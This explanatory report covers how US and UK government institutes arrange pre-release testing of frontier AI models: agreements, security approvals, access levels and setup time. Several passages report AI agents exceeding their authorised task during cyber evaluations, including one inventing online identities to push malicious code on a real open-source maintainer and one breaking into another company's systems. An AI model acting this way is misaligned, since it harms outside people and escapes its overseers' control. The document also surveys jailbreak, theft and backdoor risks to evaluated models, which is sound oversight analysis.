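# Standing access agreements and pre-cleared staff in government AI testing

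## What has to happen before a government can test an unreleased model

In pre-release testing, evaluators from outside an AI company examine a new model before the company offers it to the public. They measure what the model can do, especially its ability to help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon, and they try to get past the company's safeguards. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public institute that does this work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Before testing a model, an institute has to settle legal terms with the developer, agree on how to protect the model, get a working connection to it and approve the people who will use it. Only some of this work carries over from one model to the next.

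### The two institutes

The American institute has had three names. President Joe Biden established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The task list on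 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The British institute, UK AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it a wider remit than its American counterpart has today: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system.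 It tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Developers take part voluntarily in both the UK and the US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from the institute. In the US, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026),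 concerns models above a classified threshold of cyber capability. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but officials had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why governments run their own tests

Developers test their own models, and private evaluators test some of them too. The main argument for a government test is that governments have secret knowledge that other evaluators lack. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would remove a real obstacle, an evaluator needs to know what the obstacles are, and states keep much of that secret. For this reason, the UK government's founding paper argues that only governments can run national-security evaluations. At least one developer agrees. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the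 Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. The argument is a little weaker for CAISI than for the American government as a whole, since CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and has to turn to the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies for secret knowledge.

The other argument is independence. In 2023 most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and the UK government complained that outsiders could not verify the results. A public institute has no product to sell, but the developer still decides whether to offer a model, in which version and for how long. The institute therefore controls its tests and conclusions but not the conditions it works under. It can also be subject to political influence. Two former officials,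 speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer tie might bring the centre more money.

Testing before release gives the developer a chance to repair weaknesses before the public can exploit them, and gives the government early warning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Neither institute's test certifies that a model is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, says the science was too young to declare a system safe, and the institute's founding paper leaves release decisions to others.

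### From the offer to the first valid test

Suppose a developer that has never worked with the institute offers it an unreleased model called Heron. The aim is to run a first valid test, which means that evaluators test the agreed version, with the agreed safeguards on or off, over a connection good enough for the scores to be meaningful.

Lawyers for the developer and the institute first have to agree what evaluators may do with Heron, what they must keep confidential, and who may publish the results. The institute also needs to protect its tests. UK AISI asks for "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record the tests, because a company that kept the questions could train later models on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISSI, told FedScoop that models overfit to tests that circulate widely, so evaluators need questions that no model has seen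 (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Until both sides sign, the developer has little reason to share confidential details of Heron, which the security staff need before they can plan.

Next, security staff on both sides agree where prompts and outputs will go, who can see them and what happens if something leaks. A government official may also have to approve the computer system for material of that sensitivity, a step known as system accreditation (in the US government, an "authority to operate"). UK AISI hires outsiders to attack its own systems to find weak points, and uses one code name for each company and another for each test so that staff elsewhere do not learn whose model is being tested. The developer must consent to all this before the connection is made.

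Security can also delay testing even when the developer has no objections. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most evaluation work could resume only around the start of October.

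The developer then opens a private endpoint, an address to which the institute's software can send prompts, and issues credentials for it. The institute connects its test software and does a trial run. Setup mistakes are easy to confuse with findings. If someone leaves a safety filter on, Heron will look less capable than it is, and if the developer caps the number of queries, evaluators may not collect enough answers for a reliable score.

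Finally, the evaluators need approval. The institute decides who needs to work on Heron, and UK AISI keeps a named list for each group on a need-to-know basis. The developer may also want a say, since an evaluator who works with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. If a test uses secret material, evaluators also need a security clearance, which is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see such material. Even with a clearance, an evaluator needs a place on the list and an account to access Heron. Testing can begin once the approved evaluators can log in and the trial run has finished without problems.

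The steps overlap more than this order suggests. A government can investigate an evaluator's background while lawyers are still negotiating, and UK AISI writes its tests and even drafts its reports before it starts connecting a model, so that the tests can run as soon as the model is connected. The permissions are harder to reorder. Confidential details can be shared only after a signature, the model connected only after a security agreement, and logins issued only after the people are approved. Evaluators of a public model need almost none of this and have only their own security to arrange. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released to users in July 2026.

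### How deeply evaluators can look

The work needed to connect Heron depends on what evaluators want to do with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

At AL1, evaluators can send prompts, read the outputs and get basic information about the model. They can also see its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), try versions from earlier in training and switch filters on and off. AL2 adds a partial view of the internals. Evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). AL3 gives access to the full internals, including the activations (the values that pass through the network as it works), along with detailed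 documentation of training data and internal test results. Even at AL3, the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would most want, can stay on the developer's servers if evaluators work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3-style access on a closed model, though they thought developers could provide AL2 access. After its first year, UK AISI asked to switch safeguards off, which falls under AL1, and to fine-tune models, which falls under AL2.

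UK AISI also wanted a "helpful only" model. This is a type of reduced-safeguard model, meaning a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. If the public version refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator learns about the safeguard but can't tell whether the model is able to help. That ability matters because a user may find a way around the refusal after release. UK AISI also asks for the release version so that it can test the safeguards and compare the two. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for reduced-safeguard models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

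Access levels are a poor guide to how much security a test needs. Access to a helpful-only model counts as AL1, the shallowest level, yet a malicious evaluator could use the model in a real attack. Such a test needs tight control over who can log in and what they do, even though nobody outside the company sees the model's internals.

### Setup time, testing time and release delay

Setup time runs from the decision to test a model until evaluators can run their first valid test on it. Testing time is the time they then spend running tests and analysing the results. Release delay is how much later the model comes out than it would have without the government test. A long setup delays a release only when the release has to wait for it.

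Suppose Heron's developer plans to release it on day 60, setup takes 30 days and testing takes 14. If the two sides start setup on day 0, the evaluators finish on day 44 and the release isn't delayed. If they start on day 40, the evaluators finish on day 84, and a developer that waits for them releases Heron 24 days late. Cutting setup by 25 days, to 5, would remove that delay, because the evaluators would finish on day 59. With the early start, faster setup would not change the release date.

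If testing starts early, the final model may not exist yet. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release, so evaluators may end up testing something different from what the public gets. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that are close enough to the final one, but says it is still an open question how close they need to be. Lawyers and security staff, however, can finish their part before the final version of Heron exists.

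A developer may also refuse to delay the release, in which case a slow setup shortens the testing. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, but under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI estimates it can run automated tests within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Full expert testing can take several weeks. If a faulty connection takes up the first three days of a one-week window, evaluators lose nearly half their time, and the work they drop will probably be the slow, manual testing that finds what automated tests miss.

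Extra engineering during setup to provide deeper access can shorten the testing. With AL2's word probabilities, evaluators need fewer samples to reach a statistically sound result.

### Costs paid once and costs paid again

If Heron's developer returns six months later with a second model, some of the work from the first round can be reused. UK AISI uses one code name for the company, which carries over, and another for each test. The rest of the preparation divides similarly into work that carries over with the company and work that must be repeated for each test.

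| Setup step | Paid once | Paid again for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | A standing agreement on confidentiality, results and publication for all future models | A short model schedule with the version, access level and dates |
| Security | Accreditation of the institute's systems; common rules for handling the developer's material | A check that those protections are enough for this model |
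| Working access | A secure channel; test software that works with the developer's interface | An endpoint, credentials, any reduced-safeguard version, a trial run |
| People | Security clearances; the developer's general approval of named evaluators | A need-to-know list and accounts for this test |

Some items in the middle column, such as an evaluator's clearance or an accredited system, can serve for tests of several companies' models, which spreads the work of arranging them over more tests. Pre-cleared staff are those who already hold both the clearance and the developer's approval when a model arrives.

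A standing arrangement saves more work as the number of models grows. If *F* is the work that the two sides can do once and *V* is the work that each model brings, testing *n* models from scratch takes *n*(*F* + *V*), and testing them under a standing arrangement takes *F* + *nV*. The arrangement therefore saves (*n* − 1)*F*, which is zero for the first model. In an invented example with 40 days of one-off work and 5 days per model, four models take 60 days of work instead of 180. Saving this work leads to earlier releases only in cases like Heron's late start.

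The formula also assumes that the work covered by *F* doesn't have to be repeated. But staff leave and take their clearances with them, and UK AISI had to reopen its security arrangements after the August incident, regardless of its agreements with developers. A more capable model may also need stronger protections than the last one did. And because the system is voluntary, a developer with every standing arrangement in place can still decline to offer its next model.

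## Legal terms agreed once and reused

Before Heron's developer shares anything confidential, its lawyers and the institute's lawyers have to settle about ten points. Most concern what a government may do with a company's secrets rather than Heron itself, and the two sides would probably agree to the same terms for the next model. A standing agreement can record those terms and leave the model-specific ones to the model schedule.

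### What the lawyers have to settle

The scope of an agreement is hard to define because nobody knows what the developer will build next. "Heron" could mean the trained model alone, or the model together with the tools, memory and internet access that users will get. It could also include later updates, or versions the company uses only internally. If the definition is narrow, the institute has to ask for access again whenever the product changes, but a broad definition commits the developer to giving access to systems it hasn't built yet.

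The agreement also has to permit the tests, since developers' ordinary terms of service forbid much of what evaluators do, such as asking for working malware. The developer will want that permission to cover only testing. A company that provides a helpful-only model for evaluation may not want another agency to use it in an operation.

Intellectual property terms are simple for the model and the tests, but not for the outputs the model produces during testing. If Heron writes an exploit in response to a government prompt, the developer will want both the prompt and the exploit to train the model to refuse, but the institute will want to keep the prompt secret so that it can reuse it.

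Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, including the fact that it exists, so the lawyers spend their time on the exceptions. The institute must be able to warn other parts of government about an urgent danger. The developer will ask which parts, because the same government may be its customer and may have powers to restrict its products. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Forlini doesn't connect the controls to any CAISI test, but they give a developer's lawyers good reason to care who reads the results.

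Publication terms can compromise the institute's independence. A developer can fairly ask for time to review a report so that errors can be corrected and details that would help an attacker removed. But without a deadline, the developer can block the report by never finishing its review.

The law limits what an institute can promise about retaining records and answering freedom-of-information requests. A developer would like the institute to delete every output when testing ends, but the Federal Records Act bars American agencies from destroying records without approval from the National Archives, and evaluators need old results to compare with the next model's. Neither institute can waive its country's freedom-of-information law. Both countries have exemptions for confidential business information, although British officials relying on the exemption for commercial interests must also weigh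 the public interest. The agreement can commit officials to telling the developer about a request and hearing its objections, but not to refusing every request.

Liability used to be mainly about leaks, but a test can now also harm outsiders. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 actions UK AISI had not authorized, across 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026. One agent, running on Mythos 5, invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, victims could have blamed the institute, which had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, or the company that built the model. An American agency generally can't promise to cover a company's losses without limit, because federal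 law forbids it to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

Finally, the lawyers have to decide how much notice each side must give to end the agreement, which confidentiality duties continue afterwards, and whether a developer may cut off access during a test because it dislikes the early results.

### The standing agreement and the model schedule

Some of these points can go almost entirely into the standing agreement, while others need an entry for every model.

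| Point | Standing agreement | Model schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which kinds of model and update count, and who decides | The exact versions |
| Permitted use | Testing and research only | The types of test, and any reduced-safeguard version |
| Intellectual property | Who owns models, tests and outputs | Usually nothing |
| Confidentiality | Definition, duration and exceptions | Anything unusually sensitive, such as a launch date |
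| Who sees results | The kinds of agency that may receive them | The offices that will receive these results |
| Publication | Length of the developer's review and grounds for removing text | Date and form of the report |
| Retention | Normal periods, within the law on public records | Special treatment of dangerous outputs |
| Liability | Who bears which losses | Extra terms for an unusually risky test |
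| Freedom of information | Notice to the developer and a chance to object | Usually nothing |
| Termination | Notice period and duties that continue | The date on which access ends |

This division is common in government. NASA, for example, signs "umbrella" agreements that fix the general terms with a partner, and adds an annex for each piece of work.

In the earlier example, Heron's developer started setup on day 0, the evaluators tested from day 30 to day 44, and the release was due on day 60. An invented schedule for that test could fit on one page:

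| Item | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Versions | The release candidate with safeguards on, and a helpful-only version of the same model |
| Access level | AL1 for both versions; no fine-tuning |
| Tests | Cyberattack and chemical-weapon tests; no open internet access for agents |
| Capacity | 50,000 prompts a day for each version |
| Dates | Day 30 to day 44, when all accounts close |
| Recipients of results | The institute's cyber and chemistry teams, and one named defence agency |
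| Report | A public summary on release day; five working days for the developer's comments |
| Changes to the model | The developer gives notice, and evaluators repeat an agreed set of tests |

A project manager on each side could fill this in without a lawyer, as long as every entry stays within the standing agreement's limits. The developer may still object to some entries, such as making a helpful-only version or repeating tests in the last weeks before launch, when the model is most likely to change. Default answers in the standing agreement would help. For example, if it entitles evaluators to a helpful-only version unless the developer gives written reasons against it, the institute doesn't have to argue for one with every model.

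The schedule is not enough when a model doesn't fit the assumptions behind the standing agreement. Lawyers who had only chatbots in mind might have written nothing about an agent that opens accounts and emails strangers. The two sides then have to renegotiate the general terms and lose much of the time they had saved.

### Memoranda and research agreements

The two governments have mostly used memoranda of understanding. These normally record what both sides intend to do but contain little that a court would enforce, so they are quick to sign but also easy to abandon.

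The American institute has also used a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract Congress created in 1986 to let federal laboratories work with companies. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but only the partner can contribute money. The law behind CRADAs settles several of the ten points in advance. The laboratory must not disclose the partner's trade secrets. It can also withhold joint results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years if those results would have counted as commercial secrets had they come from the partner. The partner gets an option to license inventions that the laboratory's staff make during the joint work.

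The institute announced a CRADA with Scale AI in February 2025, under which Scale helps to write tests. The first test, DualChem, came out in October 2026, FedScoop reported. It has 600 chemistry questions on topics with both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale has run about 30 frontier models through it. The 20 months between the announcement and the release are a poor measure of how long the legal work took, because experts also had to write and review the questions. The CRADA stayed in force through two changes in the institute's name. For testing a finished model, its secrecy protections would be more useful than its licensing terms, since the institute and the developer aren't trying to invent anything together.

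The British government has published memoranda between three developers and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI. Most of the text concerns public services, scientific research and economic growth.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the earliest of these memoranda, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. Under it, the company continues its research with UK AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It is even more tentative, since it says the company's work with the institute "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum has terms for access to unreleased models.

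Google DeepMind went further in December, when it agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, so it could mean access a month before release or an hour before, and the level of access is also left open. A separate memorandum between Google DeepMind and UK AISI covers joint research and publications, including work on monitoring a model's chain of thought. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two had already been working together for two years, including on testing frontier models, so the December memoranda can't be what made testing possible.

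All three DSIT memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They do not affect any binding agreements between the parties, so the working terms for testing may be in unpublished contracts. On their own, the memoranda would save hardly any setup time because they leave almost all of the ten points open. Their value is probably political, since a company whose chief executive has signed one would find it more awkward to turn the institute away.

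### The American agreements since 2024

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers, which were memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up access to "major new models" before and after release, and joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST presented the agreements as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

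By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with AI companies to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The government hasn't said which clauses changed. NIST described the work in 2024 as research on AI safety, but in 2026 it stressed national security and said that the agreements would also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that agreed to tests so that it could fix its model might not want the government to use the results to compare it with foreign rivals.

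On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before and after release, as well as other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Microsoft announced its agreement with CAISI together with a separate one with UK AISI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Not all of these evaluations depended on the standing agreements, because the total includes tests of models that were already public, which CAISI can test without an agreement.

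NIST says the new agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI. Broad wording should make lawyers less likely to have to start again when a new kind of model appears. It also leaves more for the two sides to decide each time, and the developer has more leverage in those talks because it has the model and sets the release date. Some of these decisions seem to have become routine, since developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

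### Meta's negotiation

By late June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and the administration was pressing it to join, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta said it supported the government's aims. "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon," said its spokesperson Francis Brennan (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed 22 months earlier, and the three companies in the May announcement about seven weeks earlier. If the details were the obstacle, the agreements with those five developers had not settled them for Meta. Brennan didn't say which details were unresolved, and a company may also have commercial reasons to wait.

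Meta then took part in the White House meeting of 4 August on the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all had agreements with CAISI, had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Their chance to comment early may simply reflect their position in the industry, but a company that already works with the government can influence the rules more easily.

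Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the proposed arrangement. Neither Nolan nor Forlini reports that Meta signed the agreement it was negotiating with CAISI in June. Meta would still have to agree with CAISI on matters such as ownership and publication after accepting a general framework.

Meta was evidently able to agree terms with a private tester while its talks with the government continued. In the same week, it disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. Irregular, the private firm that set up the test environment, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Private testers don't impose export controls and aren't subject to freedom-of-information laws, so negotiating with them avoids some of the hardest points.

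### Where voluntary terms give way

The August framework is supposed to spell out how the government will protect developers' secrets, but the administration decided not to publish it. The order classifies the threshold for covered frontier models but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not share a document widely merely because it was unclassified. Semafor noted that companies that were not at the briefing may have to decide without seeing the terms whether to take part. They also can't prepare for a negotiation, so the framework saves them less time than it could.

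The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present a "national-security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Companies that publish their models' weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The reported terms also limit the access of a developer's own employees to the model during a review of up to 30 days. This could be expensive because developers use unreleased models in their own work, and an older agreement might not cover this restriction.

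Publishing a standard agreement would let smaller developers prepare and let outsiders check how much control over its reports the government had given up. The classified threshold could stay in a separate document. The drawback for the government is that every developer would know what the others had been offered, and all of them would soon demand any concession made to one.

A standing agreement also binds only those who signed it, and only for its own purposes. Anthropic had an agreement with the American institute for almost two years before the export controls of June 2026, and the agreement did not prevent them. Developers can also change their minds about giving access. eWeek reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI was getting access before release to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. By September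 the press was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new ones.

### Whether a legal duty would be faster

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right of access to general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, when the documents it requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause across the EU. The Commission can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply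 on 2 August 2026.

The Act replaces part of the negotiation by stating what the access is for and requiring officials to protect trade secrets. It leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules from the Commission. But Article 92 is a poor substitute for a pre-release testing agreement, because it works more like a power of inspection than a routine test of every new model. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the AI Office can demand access only on one of the two grounds.

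Britain has no such law. In his July evidence, Narayan defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The agents' behaviour in UK AISI's tests later that month made the question of legislation more urgent. In the US, the proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues this oversight belongs in an agency the public can question.

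Supporters of a legal duty can point to Meta. Under such a law, Meta could still have argued about details, but not indefinitely, because default terms would have applied until it agreed to others. Every developer would face the same terms, which would spare small companies a negotiation they are badly equipped for. A new minister could not change the terms just by asking for a new memorandum. Developers could no longer threaten to withhold a model to get a better deal on publication or on who sees the results.

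The case against a legal duty to provide access is that lawyers would argue about its scope instead. eWeek points out that a British law would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. If it covered only the base model, a developer could fully comply without letting evaluators test the agent that people will use. If it covered agents, someone would have to decide which of the many combinations of model and tools the developer must provide. Vague terms like "state-of-the-art", which are a nuisance in a voluntary scheme, would be worth disputing in court if fines depended on them.

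A legal duty could also reduce the help evaluators now get. It is easy to order a company to open an endpoint, but much harder to order its engineers to build a good helpful-only version or to explain odd scores on a Sunday. A company that sees the institute as an enforcer may do only what the law requires. The voluntary system has this problem too. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already calls the American framework a "de facto licensing regime", and a developer that shares this view will be cautious whether or not the law compels it to cooperate.

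A duty would probably speed up the first agreement with a reluctant developer and do little for companies that already have one. Each new model would still require work, and the duty could add to that work if lawyers began to check every schedule for legal risk. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know how often companies will contest them. Much would depend on whether a developer can withhold the model until a court has ruled, because a dispute over scope could then outlast the period before release. A law could avoid this by naming one official to decide what is covered and requiring the developer to give access while it appeals.

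## Security arrangements for the model under test

A signed agreement allows Heron's developer to share secrets with the institute, but the developer still needs to know that the institute can keep them. Most of the security plan concerns the institute's own computers, accounts and networks, which change far less often than AI models do, so a single approval should be able to last for years. But an intruder could also exploit access that is always open to evaluators. In July 2026, UK AISI found that a test setup it had accepted for earlier models was not safe enough for newer ones.

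### What the developer could lose

The worst loss would be Heron's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. Evaluators who only send prompts never handle the weights, but an intruder using their accounts could still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Heron's schedule allows 50,000 prompts a day for 14 days, or 700,000 answers from each version.

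A thief with a login to the helpful-only version could use it in an attack straight away. The institute's reports also need protection. If one listing the prompts that got past Heron's safeguards leaked before the developer had fixed those safeguards, anyone who read it could use the prompts to misuse the model. An institute that tests several leading companies' models holds several such reports, which makes it an attractive target for foreign spies.

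The developer and the testing institute have to agree where the model will run, where prompts and outputs will go, how quickly each side must report a breach, and who can cut the connection. Logging is harder to settle. The developer wants to record what comes through the evaluators' accounts, because a large number of unusual queries may be the only sign of theft, but UK AISI asks for non-logging guarantees. As a compromise, the developer could log only the account, time and volume of each session, while the institute keeps the full text and hands over the relevant part after an incident. The developer would then depend on the institute to notice anything suspicious in the text itself.

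### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

In May 2026 a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a survey of these dangers and the defences against them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. The taskforce heard from 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier labs, and some of them reviewed drafts in early 2026.

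The long list of reasons for caution in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* doesn't read as an excuse for refusing access, although Google supported the project and a developer has some interest in such a list. The first recommendation on RUSI's web page for the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations.

A bigger limitation is that the taskforce considered only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, and left out government regulators and law enforcement. Applying its findings to CAISI or UK AISI is therefore an inference. That inference is safe for stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, which are much the same problem everywhere, but less safe for controls that depend on what an evaluator can promise. For example, a private firm can agree to destroy all its data after a test, but an American agency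 is bound by federal records law.

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories and list technical, procedural and contractual controls. The table gives a selection.

| Risk | Technical control | Procedural control | Contractual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone copies the weights or distils the model | Secure hardware enclaves; environments that block exports | Session logs; personnel screening | Duty to destroy data |
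| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Endpoints limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs for distillation |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | None listed separately | None listed separately | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak: someone gets past the safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
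| Accidental exposure: someone leaks material by mistake | Tools that detect data leaving | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Access persistence: access stays open after the authorised period | Automatic expiry of credentials | Offboarding checklists | Clauses that end access on a date |

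Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. They also assign every technical control to the developer, which doesn't fit a government institute well because the institute has to secure the test platform it runs. The empty row is odd too, since they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning would help there, but they list it under jailbreaks.

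The taskforce's main product is a matrix that sets types of access against risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means that the access helps the attacker considerably, and a low one that it contributes only a little. Four of the columns matter most for standing arrangements:

| Type of access | Model theft | Jailbreak | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
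|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
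| Connected tools and environment | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements of severity and don't estimate the likelihood of an attack. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples come from outside model evaluation. For access persistence, they cite a folder of instructions for work on Anthropic's models that a contractor left open to anyone through a configuration mistake. Nobody found evidence of malicious use. The taskforce makes a plausible case that lingering access is dangerous, but it gives no example of a model being stolen through an evaluator's old account.

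The text and the matrix are also slightly inconsistent. Hurel and colleagues write that access persistence amplifies threats across every access type and level, but in the matrix they mark it "not applicable" for three of the eight types. This may be because all three involve reading information, and a thief needs to copy a file only once. The claim does hold for the access levels, since AL1, AL2 and AL3 each include at least one access type rated medium or high for persistence.

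### How a government approves a computer system

The institute must also meet its own government's security requirements. In the United States, agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. The owner of a system first judges how much harm a leak, corrupted data or an outage would cause, and rates the system low, moderate or high. The rating determines a baseline set of controls, which engineers adapt, install and document. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses. A senior official, the authorising official, then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authority to operate, sometimes with conditions, and the agency monitors the system from then on.

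This process has no standard length. It commonly takes several months, and a complicated system can take more than a year. But 18F, a former technology team in the General Services Administration, reported in 2018 that it had cut the time from six months to 30 days. An agency can save work by building on a commercial cloud service that already has federal approval, because it then has to assess only the parts it adds.

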